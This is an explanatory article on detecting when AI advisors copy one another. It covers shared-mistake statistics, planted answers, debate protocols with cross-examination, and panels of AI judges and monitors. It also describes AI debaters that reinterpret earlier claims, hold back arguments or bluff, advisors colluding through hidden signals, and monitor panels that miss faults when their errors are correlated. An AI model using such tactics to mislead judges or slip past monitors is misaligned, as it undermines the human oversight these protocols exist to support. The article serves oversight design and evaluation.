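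The scores are a less reliable guide to whether an answer is correct. Their correlation with correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert but −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter expert, so wrong answers tended to score higher with the larger one. A 7-billion-parameter direct judge reached 0.24. Across topics, the correlation between average score and average accuracy also varied by subject: it was 0.80 in mathematics and −0.56 in general knowledge.

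Qiu and colleagues' theorems cover a single advisor that deceives while the others are honest, not a group that cooperates. In one test with four advisors and a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest advisors scored higher than deceptive ones when only one advisor was deceptive, but lower when two or three were. With a much smaller expert, honest advisors mostly still scored higher.

The formula would also reward visible copying. If B repeats A's 500-word answer, the expert can predict nearly every word of one answer after reading the other, and both advisors get a very high score. Anyone using this method to compare advisors should therefore collect the answers separately.

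### Which reward to use

The choice depends mainly on what the advisors can see and whether the organiser will learn the outcome.

| What advisors can see | Outcome | Suitable reward | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Known | Each advisor's own proper score, or I-ELF if there is only one prize | Copies of one model may still give the same answers |
| Nothing | Known only for the option chosen | Zero-sum scores on forecasts for every option | Two equally good advisors both earn nothing |
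| Nothing | Never known | Multi-task peer prediction, corrected for any model the advisors may share | Advisors can cooperate using a signal the organiser doesn't have |
| Past outputs | Known | Proper scores or I-ELF, mainly on new questions | On slow questions, an old forecast is almost as good as a new one |
| Past outputs | Never known | Multi-task peer prediction on new tasks only | Advisors can reuse old answers if tasks repeat |
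| Current output | Known | A market scoring rule | Advisors may wait or bluff |
| Current output | Never known | None of these until the organiser seals the answers | Copying pays more than honest work |

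## Telling copying from honest agreement

An organiser can correct a reward for copying only if it knows which advisor to suspect, and a high rate of agreement doesn't show which one. Two advisors that are each right on 80% of questions must give the same right answer at least 60% of the time, even if neither has seen the other's work. Shared mistakes are more informative, because a question has one right answer but usually several wrong ones, and advisors that work separately should seldom pick the same wrong one.

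### What shared mistakes reveal

Suppose two advisors, A and B, answer questions with four options, and each is right 80% of the time. When an advisor is wrong, it picks one of the three wrong options at random. In one case, the advisors work independently. In the other, B copies A on a random half of the questions and works alone on the rest.

| Result on a question | If independent | If B copies half | Effect on the odds that B copies |
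|---|---|---|---|
| Both give the right answer | 64% | 72% | Multiplied by 1.125 |
| Both give the same wrong answer | 1.3% | 10.7% | Multiplied by 8 |
| They give different answers | 34.7% | 17.3% | Halved |

In the second row, copying produces a shared mistake on 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of questions, and mistakes that match by chance on the other half add 0.7%.

If 20 questions produce 14 shared right answers, two shared mistakes and four disagreements, the odds change by a factor of 1.125¹⁴ × 8² × ½⁴, or about 21. The two mistakes contribute a factor of 64, and the 14 right answers together contribute about 5. If B does copy half its answers, the odds reach 100 to 1 after about 25 questions on average.

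### Detecting copiers without an answer key

*Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) turns this reasoning into a method for combining facts from websites that may copy each other. The method starts with a prior probability that two sources are dependent and updates the odds using the three kinds of result. In the 20-question example, a prior of 20% rises to 84%.

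The calculation requires knowing which answers are wrong, and often nobody does. Dong and colleagues therefore estimate the copying and the truth together:

1. Estimate the probability of copying for each pair of sources.
2. Count the votes for each answer, giving less weight to votes that are probably copies.
3. Treat the winning answers as true, re-estimate the copying, and repeat until the winners stop changing.

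In their example, five sources list the employers of five researchers. Only the first source is right about everyone, and the fourth and fifth copy the third. A simple majority vote gets three of the employers wrong. In the first round, the method gives an 87% probability that the first two sources are dependent, because they share three answers. Those answers then win the vote, so the method treats them as true and the probability falls to 18%. The probabilities for the three sources that really are dependent stay above 95%.

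If the advisors differ in skill, their shared answers are also evidence of who copied whom. Suppose A is right 90% of the time when working alone and B 60%, and one of them copies half its answers from the other. Each shared right answer favours A as the source by 1.26 to 1, and each shared mistake favours B by 3.6 to 1. If they are equally skilled, the answers are no evidence of which one copied.

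The researchers also tried the method on the author lists that 877 online bookstores gave for computer science books. Of 2,916 pairs of stores with at least ten books in common, 508 were probably dependent. On 100 books whose covers the researchers had checked, the best version of the method got 89% of the author lists right, compared with 71% for a majority vote.

A copier can evade the method by copying less. In one simulation, colluding sources tried to establish a false answer against 25 other sources. They needed about 500 members to succeed when they copied 80% of their answers, but only six when they copied half and filled in the rest at random. The method started by assuming that copiers copy 80% of the time, which makes each disagreement count 5 to 1 against copying, so the half-copiers looked independent.

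With only two advisors, there is no wider vote to establish the truth. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) find some shared mistakes without an answer key by asking models about opposite claims, for example that 61 is below 72 and that 61 is above 72. If two models each accept both claims, they must share a mistake. The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the check caught between 30% and 78% of the shared mistakes in their text answers.

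### AI models share mistakes without copying

The 8-to-1 figure assumes that independent advisors make unrelated mistakes, but AI models don't.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. Across 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Across 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did accurate models from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions, found that when models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

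Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced a measure called CAPA, which removes the agreement that two models' accuracy would produce by chance:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

CAPA can use the probabilities a model gives to each option, but it also works with plain answers. In the four-option example, independent advisors agree on 65.3% of questions and the half-copier agrees with A on 82.7%, so its CAPA is 0.5. In general, if B copies a share *c* of its answers and the rest are independent, CAPA equals *c*. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers and found that CAPA rose with accuracy. More capable models therefore look more like copiers of each other. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

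Newer models show the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. An advisor that copied half its answers from an equally good one, and was otherwise independent, would have an error correlation of 0.5. **Judged by their errors alone, three models from different companies look as if they copied each other more than half the time.**

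Using models from different families reduces shared errors only a little. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models, reading their verdicts from their internal activations. The average error correlation was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 between families.

Forecasters' errors can be strongly correlated even when their forecasts are unrelated, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all of them. Two forecasters who chose their numbers independently at random, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, would have an error correlation of 0.86 on questions where the event happens half the time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions, and concludes that the models behave like a single forecaster with some noise.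 But shared outcomes can produce a correlation that high without any shared bias, so the figure isn't evidence of one.

### Choosing a fair baseline

Ignoring shared errors leads to false accusations of copying. Two honest models might each be right 80% of the time, have an error correlation of 0.5, and choose the same wrong option 60% of the time when both are wrong. If an organiser applied the factors of 1.125, 8 and ½ to their answers, the odds would favour copying by 100 to 1 after about 50 questions.

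With the correct baseline for these models, a shared mistake favours copying by only 1.9 to 1, and a shared right answer by 1.06 to 1. A disagreement still counts 2 to 1 against copying. Detecting an advisor that copies half its answers therefore takes about 80 questions instead of 25.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) estimates part of this baseline from other models' answers. For each pair among 38 models, it calculates how often wrong answers from the other 36 coincide on each question. Agreement on a tempting wrong option that every model chooses then counts for little.

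This correction doesn't account for hard questions that both models get wrong. In the example, it predicts that the two models will give the same wrong answer on 7% of the questions that at least one of them misses. The honest pair would do so on 26%, and a pair with a half-copier on 57%. An organiser should therefore also compare A and B with pairs of models that couldn't see each other's answers.

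Those comparison models need to be about as capable as the models suspected of copying. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between frontier models from different providers, but only 0.07 between frontier models and weaker open-weight ones. If the organiser used weak models as the baseline, two honest frontier models would look as if they were copying.

Two models can also agree by coincidence because they favour the same answer position, for example if both choose the first option whenever they are unsure. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) controls for this by shuffling the labels of each model's wrong answers while keeping their overall distribution. But its comparison of GPT and Claude models covers only 46 questions, and a result based on 12 shared failures didn't reach statistical significance. Good advisors make few mistakes, so this kind of evidence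 accumulates slowly.

Matching mistakes can come from shared origins as well as from copying during the test, and even a very high match rate doesn't show the cause. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although they knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Two of Meta's Llama models matched on 97% of such questions, but in that case one was known to be built from the other's language model.

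### Watching who moves first

When advisors answer repeatedly, the order of their changes may reveal a copier. *Weight Copying in Bittensor* gives a formal definition of a delayed copy. B's series of outputs is a copy of A's if, for every round *t*, there is a delay *d* longer than a minimum δ such that

distance(B's output at *t*, A's output at *t* − *d*) ≤ ε.

The delay can differ from round to round. A larger ε or a smaller δ makes more series count as copies.

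The definition is flawed because two series can each count as a copy of the other. Suppose A's forecasts follow a weekly cycle and B repeats them a day late. B's forecast today matches A's from yesterday, but A's forecast today also matches B's from six days ago. The paper suggests counting matches only within a limited delay, much as copyright expires, but an advisor could still briefly publish a wide range of outputs so that everyone else's later ones match something in its record. The definition can also class an honest validator with a slow connection as a copier.

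Comparing changes in forecasts works better than comparing their levels. If B makes full use of what it can see, A's change yesterday shouldn't help anyone predict B's change today, because B has already taken it into account. But if B submits A's forecast a day late, B's change today equals A's change yesterday. B's past changes don't predict those of an honest, well-informed A. This test identifies the follower, but it can't distinguish a copier from an advisor that reads the same news a day later.

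Spiro used a related test to check whether human forecasters on Metaculus had begun to follow AI models after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The study took 179 questions that were open before and after the launch and regressed the change in the crowd's forecast on two distances: from the old forecast to the eventual outcome, and from the old forecast to the models' forecast. The crowd moved towards the models, with a correlation of 0.20. But once the regression accounted for movement towards the outcome, the models' forecast had a weight of only 0.023, with a standard error of 0.025. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size, so it doesn't rule out some copying.

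### Planting false answers

An organiser can show B a false answer that nobody would reach independently and see whether B repeats it, rather than wait for a revealing mistake.

In February 2011, Google revealed that it had done this to Microsoft's search engine, Bing. NDTV reported that Google invented about 100 nonsense queries, such as "hiybbprqag", and attached unrelated results, such as a theatre seating chart. Twenty Google engineers then searched for these terms using Internet Explorer with the Bing toolbar and clicked on the planted results. Bing soon showed the planted results for seven to nine of the queries. According to eWeek's *Microsoft's Bing is Copying Google Web-Search Results*, Google didn't know why the rest failed.

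Even a few matches were strong evidence that information had travelled from Google to Bing, because the planted results had no other source. The matches did not show that Bing had read Google's pages. Microsoft replied that it collected browsing data from users who had agreed to share it, and used this data as one of more than 1,000 signals in its rankings.

Because the success rate is low, a similar test would need many planted answers. If B repeats 7% of them, ten planted answers give only about a 50% chance of at least one match, and a 95% chance requires 42.

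To test whether advisor B copies advisor A, the organiser of a contest can show B, and only B, a planted answer in place of A's real one, and leave those questions out of the scores. The best planted answer is a wrong option that other models almost never choose. If an honest B would choose it 1% of the time, a single match is about 50 times as likely from a B that copies half the time as from an honest one. Planted answers work best on questions that B can't easily check, because a copier that knows the subject will reject an obvious error.

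### Hiding the rival's answers at random

A gentler test requires no false answers. The organiser shows B its rival's answers on a random half of the questions, hides them on the other half, and compares how often the two advisors agree in each half. Shared training and tempting wrong options affect both halves equally, so any difference beyond chance must come from seeing the answers.

In the four-option example, agreement would be about 65% on the hidden half and 83% on the visible half. With 50 questions in each half, the expected difference is about two standard errors. If the advisors already agree on 85% of questions without seeing each other's answers, copying half the answers raises agreement to 92.5%, and the test needs about 280 questions in total to give an expected difference of two standard errors.

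The hidden half also shows how well B performs without A, which a company needs to know before it drops A and keeps B. The organiser has to hide A's earlier answers to those questions too, and make sure B can't find them elsewhere. A rise in agreement on the visible half shows that B uses A's answers, but B may have a good reason to if it finds them persuasive.

For forecasts, the organiser can add a small random amount to each of A's numbers before showing them to B. Because these amounts are random, B's forecasts can track them only if B is using the numbers it was shown. If B's forecasts rise by half a point for every point added, B is giving A's forecast half the weight.

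AI advisors allow a more precise comparison, because the same model can answer every question twice in separate sessions, once with its rival's answer and once without. ForecastBench does this with its own test models, using the market price in place of a rival's answer. In 29 of the 30 runs that Dominus compared, the models scored better when they could see the price.

### Testing whether B adds information

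An advisor may read its rival's forecasts and still contribute something of its own. To check, the organiser can fit the outcomes to both advisors' forecasts:

log odds of the event = α + β_A × (log odds from A) + β_B × (log odds from B).

The log odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). If A is correct and B submits A's forecast from yesterday, B's weight β_B is zero because yesterday's forecast adds no information to today's. In the earlier two-clue example, both weights are 1 because the clues' errors are independent.

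If B copies A exactly, the regression can't determine the weights, because any split between two identical forecasts fits equally well. A better measure is how much the fit improves when the organiser adds B's forecasts to a regression that already contains A's. For an exact copy, the improvement is zero. In the two-clue example, it is 0.069 per question in logarithmic score.

B can add information even if its forecasts are worse than A's. If B's clue were right only 60% of the time, B would have a worse Brier score than A but should still get a weight of 1. Dominus found that 442 of 527 ForecastBench entries scored significantly worse than the market, but this alone doesn't show that they contained no information beyond the market's.

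Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) applied the added-information test to ForecastBench, with the market price as A. It used 370,972 forecasts from 25 rounds between July 2024 and May 2026. The models improved the fit by only about 0.001 per question, and newer models did no better than older ones. Superforecasters, who like the models could see the price, improved it by about 0.09, although this figure comes from 23 people in a single round.

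Vaticinus Research, which develops forecasting systems itself, also found some evidence, though fragile, that research agents submitted by outside teams added slightly more. The main result describes models that the benchmark ran with standard prompts, so it doesn't settle what specialised forecasting agents can add.

The test is better at judging a group of advisors than at ranking individuals. When the researchers split the questions in half at random, rankings by regression weight had a reliability of only 0.22, compared with 0.87 for rankings by Brier score. Small samples also exaggerate the improvement in fit, because adding even a useless forecast to the regression appears to improve the fit by about 1/(2*n*) per question, where *n* is the number of questions. With 50 questions this is 0.01, ten times the models' measured contribution, so the organiser has to subtract it or test the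 fitted formula on new questions.

Subtracting the market's score from each advisor's score doesn't solve the problem. If everyone answers the same questions, this subtracts the same amount from every advisor and leaves the ranking unchanged, so the best copier still does well.

Leaked outcomes can also look like skill in the added-information test. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that information from after the forecast date can reach a model in many ways and make its results hard to trust. A model that has seen the outcome will appear to know far more than the market. In Spiro's data, all three models were correct and more than 95% confident on 27% of the questions, which the study flagged as likely leaks. Karger, Chen and Halawi (2024), in *ForecastBench*, avoid such leaks by using only questions whose answers nobody knows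 when the forecasts are due.

An agent forecasting an unresolved question can look up the current market price, even if the organiser leaves it out of the prompt. For part of its evaluation, *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) therefore used 232 questions on which the agents could search the web but not visit prediction-market sites. The agents could still find the price in a news article that quoted it.

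## Running a debate between advisors that read each other

Most of the protections so far keep advisor B from seeing advisor A's current answer before B has given its own. A debate can't hide everything this way, because each debater is supposed to find the flaws in what the other said.

*AI safety via debate* (Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, 2018) proposes debate as a way to supervise AI. Two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a less capable judge, either a person or another AI model, picks the winner. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) describes the hope behind this proposal, which is that if developers train the debaters to win, each debater's best strategy will be to tell the truth as convincingly as it can.

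Debate should work because the advisors can refute each other. A judge who can't find the faulty step in a long argument may still recognise it when an opponent points it out, so a false answer should be harder to defend than to attack. But an opponent that has read the argument can also adopt its conclusion, reinterpret its own earlier claims to avoid an objection, or hold back a weak argument until nobody can reply.

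### When a debater adopts its opponent's answer

Researchers usually try to prevent copying by assigning the sides. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) gave each debater one of two answers to defend, on a question about a story the judge couldn't read. Debaters with the wrong answer still often conceded. The researchers reduced this by using the most tempting wrong answer and adjusting the prompts. Concessions make the judge's task too easy, so a good result with debaters that tend to be honest may not carry over to deceptive ones.

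A debater can also drift towards its opponent's position without conceding. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, worried that both debaters would end up making the same claim in different words, so they required each debater to stay consistent with a broader position. In one example, a debater arguing that American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s focused on exploratory research must argue as if such aircraft had never existed. It therefore can't accept its opponent's account and then quibble about the word "exploratory".

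Kenton and colleagues let one debater defend the answer it would have given if asked directly, and assigned the other answer to its opponent. They compared this with a consultancy, in which a single AI argues for the answer it chose and the judge asks it questions. When the AI had chosen the wrong answer, judges noticed much more often in the debate than in the consultancy. When it had chosen the right answer, judges did slightly worse in the debate, because the opponent sometimes persuaded them that the answer was wrong.

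The researchers left it to future work to study debates in which both sides choose their answers freely, but a simple example shows the problem. Suppose there are two possible answers, and B hears A's choice before making its own. A is right 80% of the time, and the judge picks the right answer in 75% of debates, whoever is defending it. If B always opposes A, it wins 35% of the time: when A is right and the judge is wrong (0.8 × 0.25), or when A is wrong and the judge is right (0.2 × 0.75). If B adopts A's answer, there is nothing to debate, and B gets half a point if the organiser splits it. A B that doesn't know which answer is right will therefore always agree, and nobody will challenge A's wrong answers.

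An informed B is more useful. If B thinks A is wrong with probability *q*, opposing A gives it a 0.25 + 0.5*q* chance of winning the point. If agreeing earns B a share *t* of the point, B should oppose A whenever *q* is above 2*t* − 0.5. When agreeing earns half the point, B opposes only answers that it thinks are probably wrong. When agreeing earns 0.3, B opposes any answer that it thinks has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. When agreeing earns less than 0.25, B opposes even answers it knows are right.

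Opposing every answer from A would lower accuracy from 80% to 75%. Out of 100 answers, the judge would reject 15 of the 20 wrong ones but also 20 of the 80 right ones.

The organiser can do better by recording each advisor's position before it sees the other's, and holding a debate only if the two differ. If B is also right 80% of the time and its errors are independent of A's, the two agree on 68% of questions and are right on 94% of those. Debates settle the remaining 32%, and overall accuracy rises to 88%. An uninformed B can only guess, so it matches A on 50% of questions instead of 68%. 100 questions are usually enough to detect that difference.

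Real AI models share many of their mistakes, so some matching answers will be wrong. To find them, the organiser can make B argue the other side on a random sample of the questions where the two advisors agree.

### Speaking in turn or at the same time

The organiser of a debate has to decide how much each debater sees of the other's speeches. With simultaneous turns, both debaters write at the same time and see only the speeches from earlier rounds. With sequential turns, the second speaker also reads the first speaker's current speech. In a three-round sequential debate, the second speaker can therefore answer all three of its opponent's speeches, while the first speaker can answer only two. With simultaneous turns, each debater can answer two.

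Babichenko proved that no scoring test works when advisors speak in a fixed order and only the chosen advice is tried. A debate judge can also examine the arguments, so the proof doesn't settle whether speaking order matters in a debate. Experiments on this question have had conflicting results.

Kenton and colleagues sampled 128 questions from each of nine sets with known answers. They found no significant difference in judges' accuracy between debates with sequential turns and those with simultaneous turns, and concluded that any advantage from speaking second was unimportant.

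Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, had four models debate 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. Each of the six pairings held 290 sequential debates, and an unbiased judge should have favoured the second speaker in about half of them. The second speaker won significantly more than half in every pairing except o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash. In the other five pairings, the second speaker must have won at least 162 of the 290 debates (56%), the minimum for significance at the usual 5% level.

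*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, October 2026) found the opposite. In the study, 369 people read a debate between two AI systems and then tried to identify the culprit in a detective story. Participants were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, which means they chose the first speaker's suspect 59% of the time even when that speaker was arguing for the wrong one.

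| | Kenton and colleagues | Carro and colleagues (2025) | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | Language models | One language model | 369 people |
| Questions | Nine sets with known answers | 145 without known answers | Four detective stories |
| What they compared | Accuracy with sequential and simultaneous turns | Wins by the second speaker and an even split | Accuracy with the truth first and second |
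| Result | No significant difference | Second speaker won at least 56% in five of six pairings | First speaker won about 61% |

### Why the results differ

Kenton and colleagues compared average accuracy, so they could have missed a substantial bias towards the second speaker. If the truthful side speaks second in half of the debates, such a bias helps the judge in those debates and misleads it in the rest. Suppose a judge would be right 77% of the time without the bias. With it, the judge might be right 85% of the time when the truthful side speaks second and 67% when it speaks first, which averages 76%. Over 1,152 questions, chance alone typically moves the difference between two such averages by nearly 2 points, so a 1-point loss would be hard to detect.

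In the 2025 experiment by Carro and colleagues, the second speaker may have tended to get the easier side. The opening speaker chose its position after reading a description of the judge's character, and its opponent got the other position. The researchers had written the description to clash with the opening model's own views, so the model often argued against them. But the actual judge did not play that character and was instructed to be objective. For a given question, it favoured the same side in an average of 86% of the sequential debates, regardless of which models were arguing. If the opening speaker took the side the judge disliked in 60% of debates, the second speaker would win 57% of them even if speaking order had no effect.

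Liu and colleagues' result may reflect differences between the stories. The truthful side always spoke first in the same two stories and second in the other two. If the culprit looked guiltier in the first pair, accuracy would be higher there regardless of who spoke first. A random division of four stories puts the two easiest in the truth-first pair one time in six, and recruiting more participants doesn't reduce that risk.

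The design of that experiment also weakened the second speaker. Debaters couldn't introduce new evidence in their rebuttals, which made the last word less valuable. In 64 of the 68 debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to be more manipulative, for example by adding jargon, but left the other side's speeches unchanged. When they rewrote the first speaker's arguments, the second speaker's replies still addressed the original version, which the participants never saw.

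A judge may also favour the debater who appears first or second in the transcript, even if neither debater has seen more than the other. Khan and colleagues tested for this by showing the judge each transcript twice, with the debaters' order swapped. Language models, especially weaker ones, often changed their verdicts, while human judges showed little bias. Swapping works with simultaneous turns because speeches in the same round don't reply to each other. In a sequential debate, it would put the second speaker's replies before the speeches they answer.

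An organiser can measure the effect of speaking order by running four debates on each question, so that each advisor defends each answer once as first speaker and once as second. Detecting a 10-point difference in the judge's accuracy takes roughly 200 debates in each order, spread over many questions.

The format can also affect which advisor looks better. In the 2025 experiment, GPT-4o was more persuasive than Gemini 2.0 Flash when they spoke simultaneously, and their ratings imply that GPT-4o would win about 58% of their debates. When they took turns, Gemini was very slightly ahead. Another model, o3, came first in both formats.

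### What debaters gain from reading each other

Despite these problems, reading the opponent may help the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) compared debate with formats in which the two sides never see each other. The debaters were versions of Llama 3 8B, a small language model, trained to argue about short stories. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, could read only the parts of each story that the debaters quoted.

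| Format | What the judge reads | Do the two sides read each other? | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | The case for one answer | There is no other side | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | The case for each answer, scored separately and then averaged | No | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both cases together | No | 75% |
| Debate | Both cases together | Yes, after the opening speeches | 77% |

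Most of the improvement came from showing the judge both cases. Debate beat double consultancy by only 2 points, and some of that difference may have come from training, since the debaters had trained against an opponent and the consultants had trained to convince the judge without one.

A further experiment separated the effect of training from the effect of reading the opponent's speech. Arnesen and colleagues trained new models to give just one speech each. Neither side has then read the other's speech, so the judge evaluates a one-turn debate in the same form as a double consultancy. The models differ only in how they were trained. A consultant's reward depended on how convincing its speech was alone, and a debater's on how convincing its speech was beside one for the other answer.

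Judges were equally accurate with both kinds of model at the start of training. From halfway through, every saved version of the debate model led to more accurate verdicts than every version of the consultancy model, although the difference from the final consultancy version wasn't statistically significant. **Competition improved the arguments even though the debaters never saw each other's speeches.**

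The amount that models trained for two turns quoted from the story suggests why. By the end of training, debaters quoted almost twice as many words as at the start. Consultants quoted 70% fewer, but their results varied so much that this drop was barely significant. A consultant can win by confidently repeating its claims if the judge sees nothing better.

Judges were as accurate after one turn as after a second turn of replies. Kenton and colleagues also found no significant difference between one round and three. Khan and colleagues found that extra rounds didn't help a strong judge and made a weaker one less accurate.

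The judges may be at fault. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which their strongest judge chose the wrong answer. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error of its own, often after the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument. Better judges might make more use of replies. All three studies also used models from 2024 or earlier, so they provide little evidence about how well current models can refute each other.

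The 2026 study by Carro and colleagues used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, for both debaters. Debates about unfamiliar scientific and technical subjects raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single consultant didn't improve it. Among AI judges, accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2 but fell from 85.3% to 78.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, a drop that was just short of statistical significance. These results support using debate with human judges, but they don't show whether people benefited from the debaters' replies to each other or just from seeing both sides.

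Organisers shouldn't rely on debaters to admit that they are losing. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 policy debates among ten models and privately asked each model for its chance of winning. The average estimate was 72.9% after the opening speeches, which each model wrote without seeing its opponent's. It rose to 83.3% by the end, and in 62% of the debates both sides ended up giving themselves at least a 75% chance. Even models debating copies of themselves, which knew their chance was exactly 50%, raised their estimates to 57% on average.

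### Questioning an earlier copy

An advisor whose opening speech is sealed can still reinterpret its words after reading the reply. Suppose advisor A argues for repairing a server because it is "reliable", and advisor B replies with a log showing that the server crashed last week. A can then say it meant reliable over the whole year. If B had instead produced a poor record for the year, A could have said it meant reliable in recent weeks.

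Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano proposed a remedy called cross-examination in their 2020 write-up of progress on debate. B can question a copy of A from an earlier point in the debate, which hasn't seen anything said since. In the server example:

1. The organiser saves a copy of A immediately after its opening speech.
2. B asks the copy whether "reliable" means that the server has had no crashes in the past month.
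3. The copy answers without having seen the log. If it says yes, the log refutes it. If it says no, the judge learns that the original claim was weaker than it sounded.
4. The judge reads the copy's answer alongside the rest of the debate and holds A to it.

If the debater is a language model, the organiser can create such a copy by giving the model the transcript up to that point, followed by B's question. This wouldn't work with a human debater, who can't forget what the opponent has said since.

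B's question can give away the objection. If B asks, "Does your claim allow for last Tuesday's crash?", the copy learns exactly what it needs to avoid. B should therefore use neutral wording, and can hide the important question among several others.

A's copy may give a different answer from the one A would have given, because language models usually generate words partly at random. The organiser can therefore put the same question to several copies. If half say that "reliable" covers the past month and half say that it doesn't, the judge shouldn't give the claim much weight. The judge also shouldn't reward copies that evade the question.

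Cross-examination is less useful against an argument so long and complicated that nobody can find the error. Arnesen and colleagues call this the obfuscated arguments problem, which Barnes and Christiano had identified earlier. An earlier copy of A can defend each step consistently without knowing which one is wrong, and B may not be able to give the judge a short rebuttal.

### A procedure for comparing two advisors

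An organiser can limit what each advisor reads until it has committed itself, while still allowing replies:

1. **Seal the positions.** Each advisor submits its answer before seeing the other's, either privately or with a cryptographic commitment. If the answers differ, the debate goes ahead. If they match, the organiser records the agreement and assigns opposite sides on a random sample of such questions.
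2. **Seal the opening speeches.** Each advisor makes its full case knowing which answer its opponent will defend, but not how.
3. **Reveal both openings and save a copy of each advisor** from just before it read the other's speech.
4. **Collect the rebuttals simultaneously.** Each advisor may first question the saved copy of its opponent. Neither sees the other's rebuttal before submitting its own.
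5. **Show the judge the debate twice,** with the advisors' order swapped. If the verdict changes, the debate counts as a tie.

The evidence for these steps is uneven.

| Step | What the experiments offer |
|---|---|
| Sealed positions | Kenton and colleagues let one debater choose its answer but left free choice by both to future work |
| Sealed openings | Arnesen and colleagues found that one sealed speech from each side served the judge as well as two rounds |
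| Simultaneous rebuttals | They remove the second speaker's extra reply, but Khan and colleagues and others found no gain in accuracy from more rounds |
| Cross-examination | Kenton and colleagues list it as future work |
| Swapped order | Khan and colleagues used it to offset the bias of AI judges, while Kenton and colleagues found that it left average accuracy unchanged |

None of these studies combined all five steps. An organiser with a limited budget should start with sealed openings and a swapped order, then test whether rebuttals make the judge more accurate on questions with known answers. If rebuttals don't help, dropping them also removes the advisors' last chance to tailor their speeches to each other.

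## Combining several AI overseers without letting them copy each other

The result of even a well-run debate depends on the judge. Developers who don't want to rely on a single judge often use a panel of AI judges. Some panels choose the better of two answers, and developers then train another model on those choices. Others monitor an AI agent's work and flag anything that looks wrong. In both roles, a panel can outperform its individual members only if they make different mistakes.

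### What a panel gains from separate mistakes

Take five judges who are each right 80% of the time and whose errors are independent. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are, which has a probability of

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.94.

If the other four judges copy the first, the majority is right only 80% of the time. The accuracy is the same if only two copy, because the first judge's verdict then has three of the five votes.

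| Judges who copy the first | Majority is right | Unanimous verdicts that are wrong | Faults missed if one alarm is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| One | 90% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Two | 80% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Three | 80% | 5.9% | 4% |
| Four | 80% | 20% | 20% |

The last column is for monitors that each catch 80% of faults, with a rule that any single alarm stops the work. Each additional copier multiplies the number of missed faults by five. Stopping at any single alarm also produces many false alarms. If each monitor wrongly flags 20% of sound cases, five independent monitors will together flag 67% of them.

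### How many votes a panel is worth

Judges can lose much of this benefit without copying, because AI models share many of their mistakes anyway. A common summary of the loss is the effective number of votes. If *n* judges are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, the average of their errors varies as much as it would for

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.5 therefore count as 9/5 = 1.8. Adding more judges barely helps, because the result can't exceed 1/*r*, which is 2 in this case.

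*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on classifying how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority view of 100 human annotators. The panel was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and its best member on 71.8%. In a simulation, a panel of judges with the same individual error rates but independent errors was right about 94% of the time. When all nine real judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

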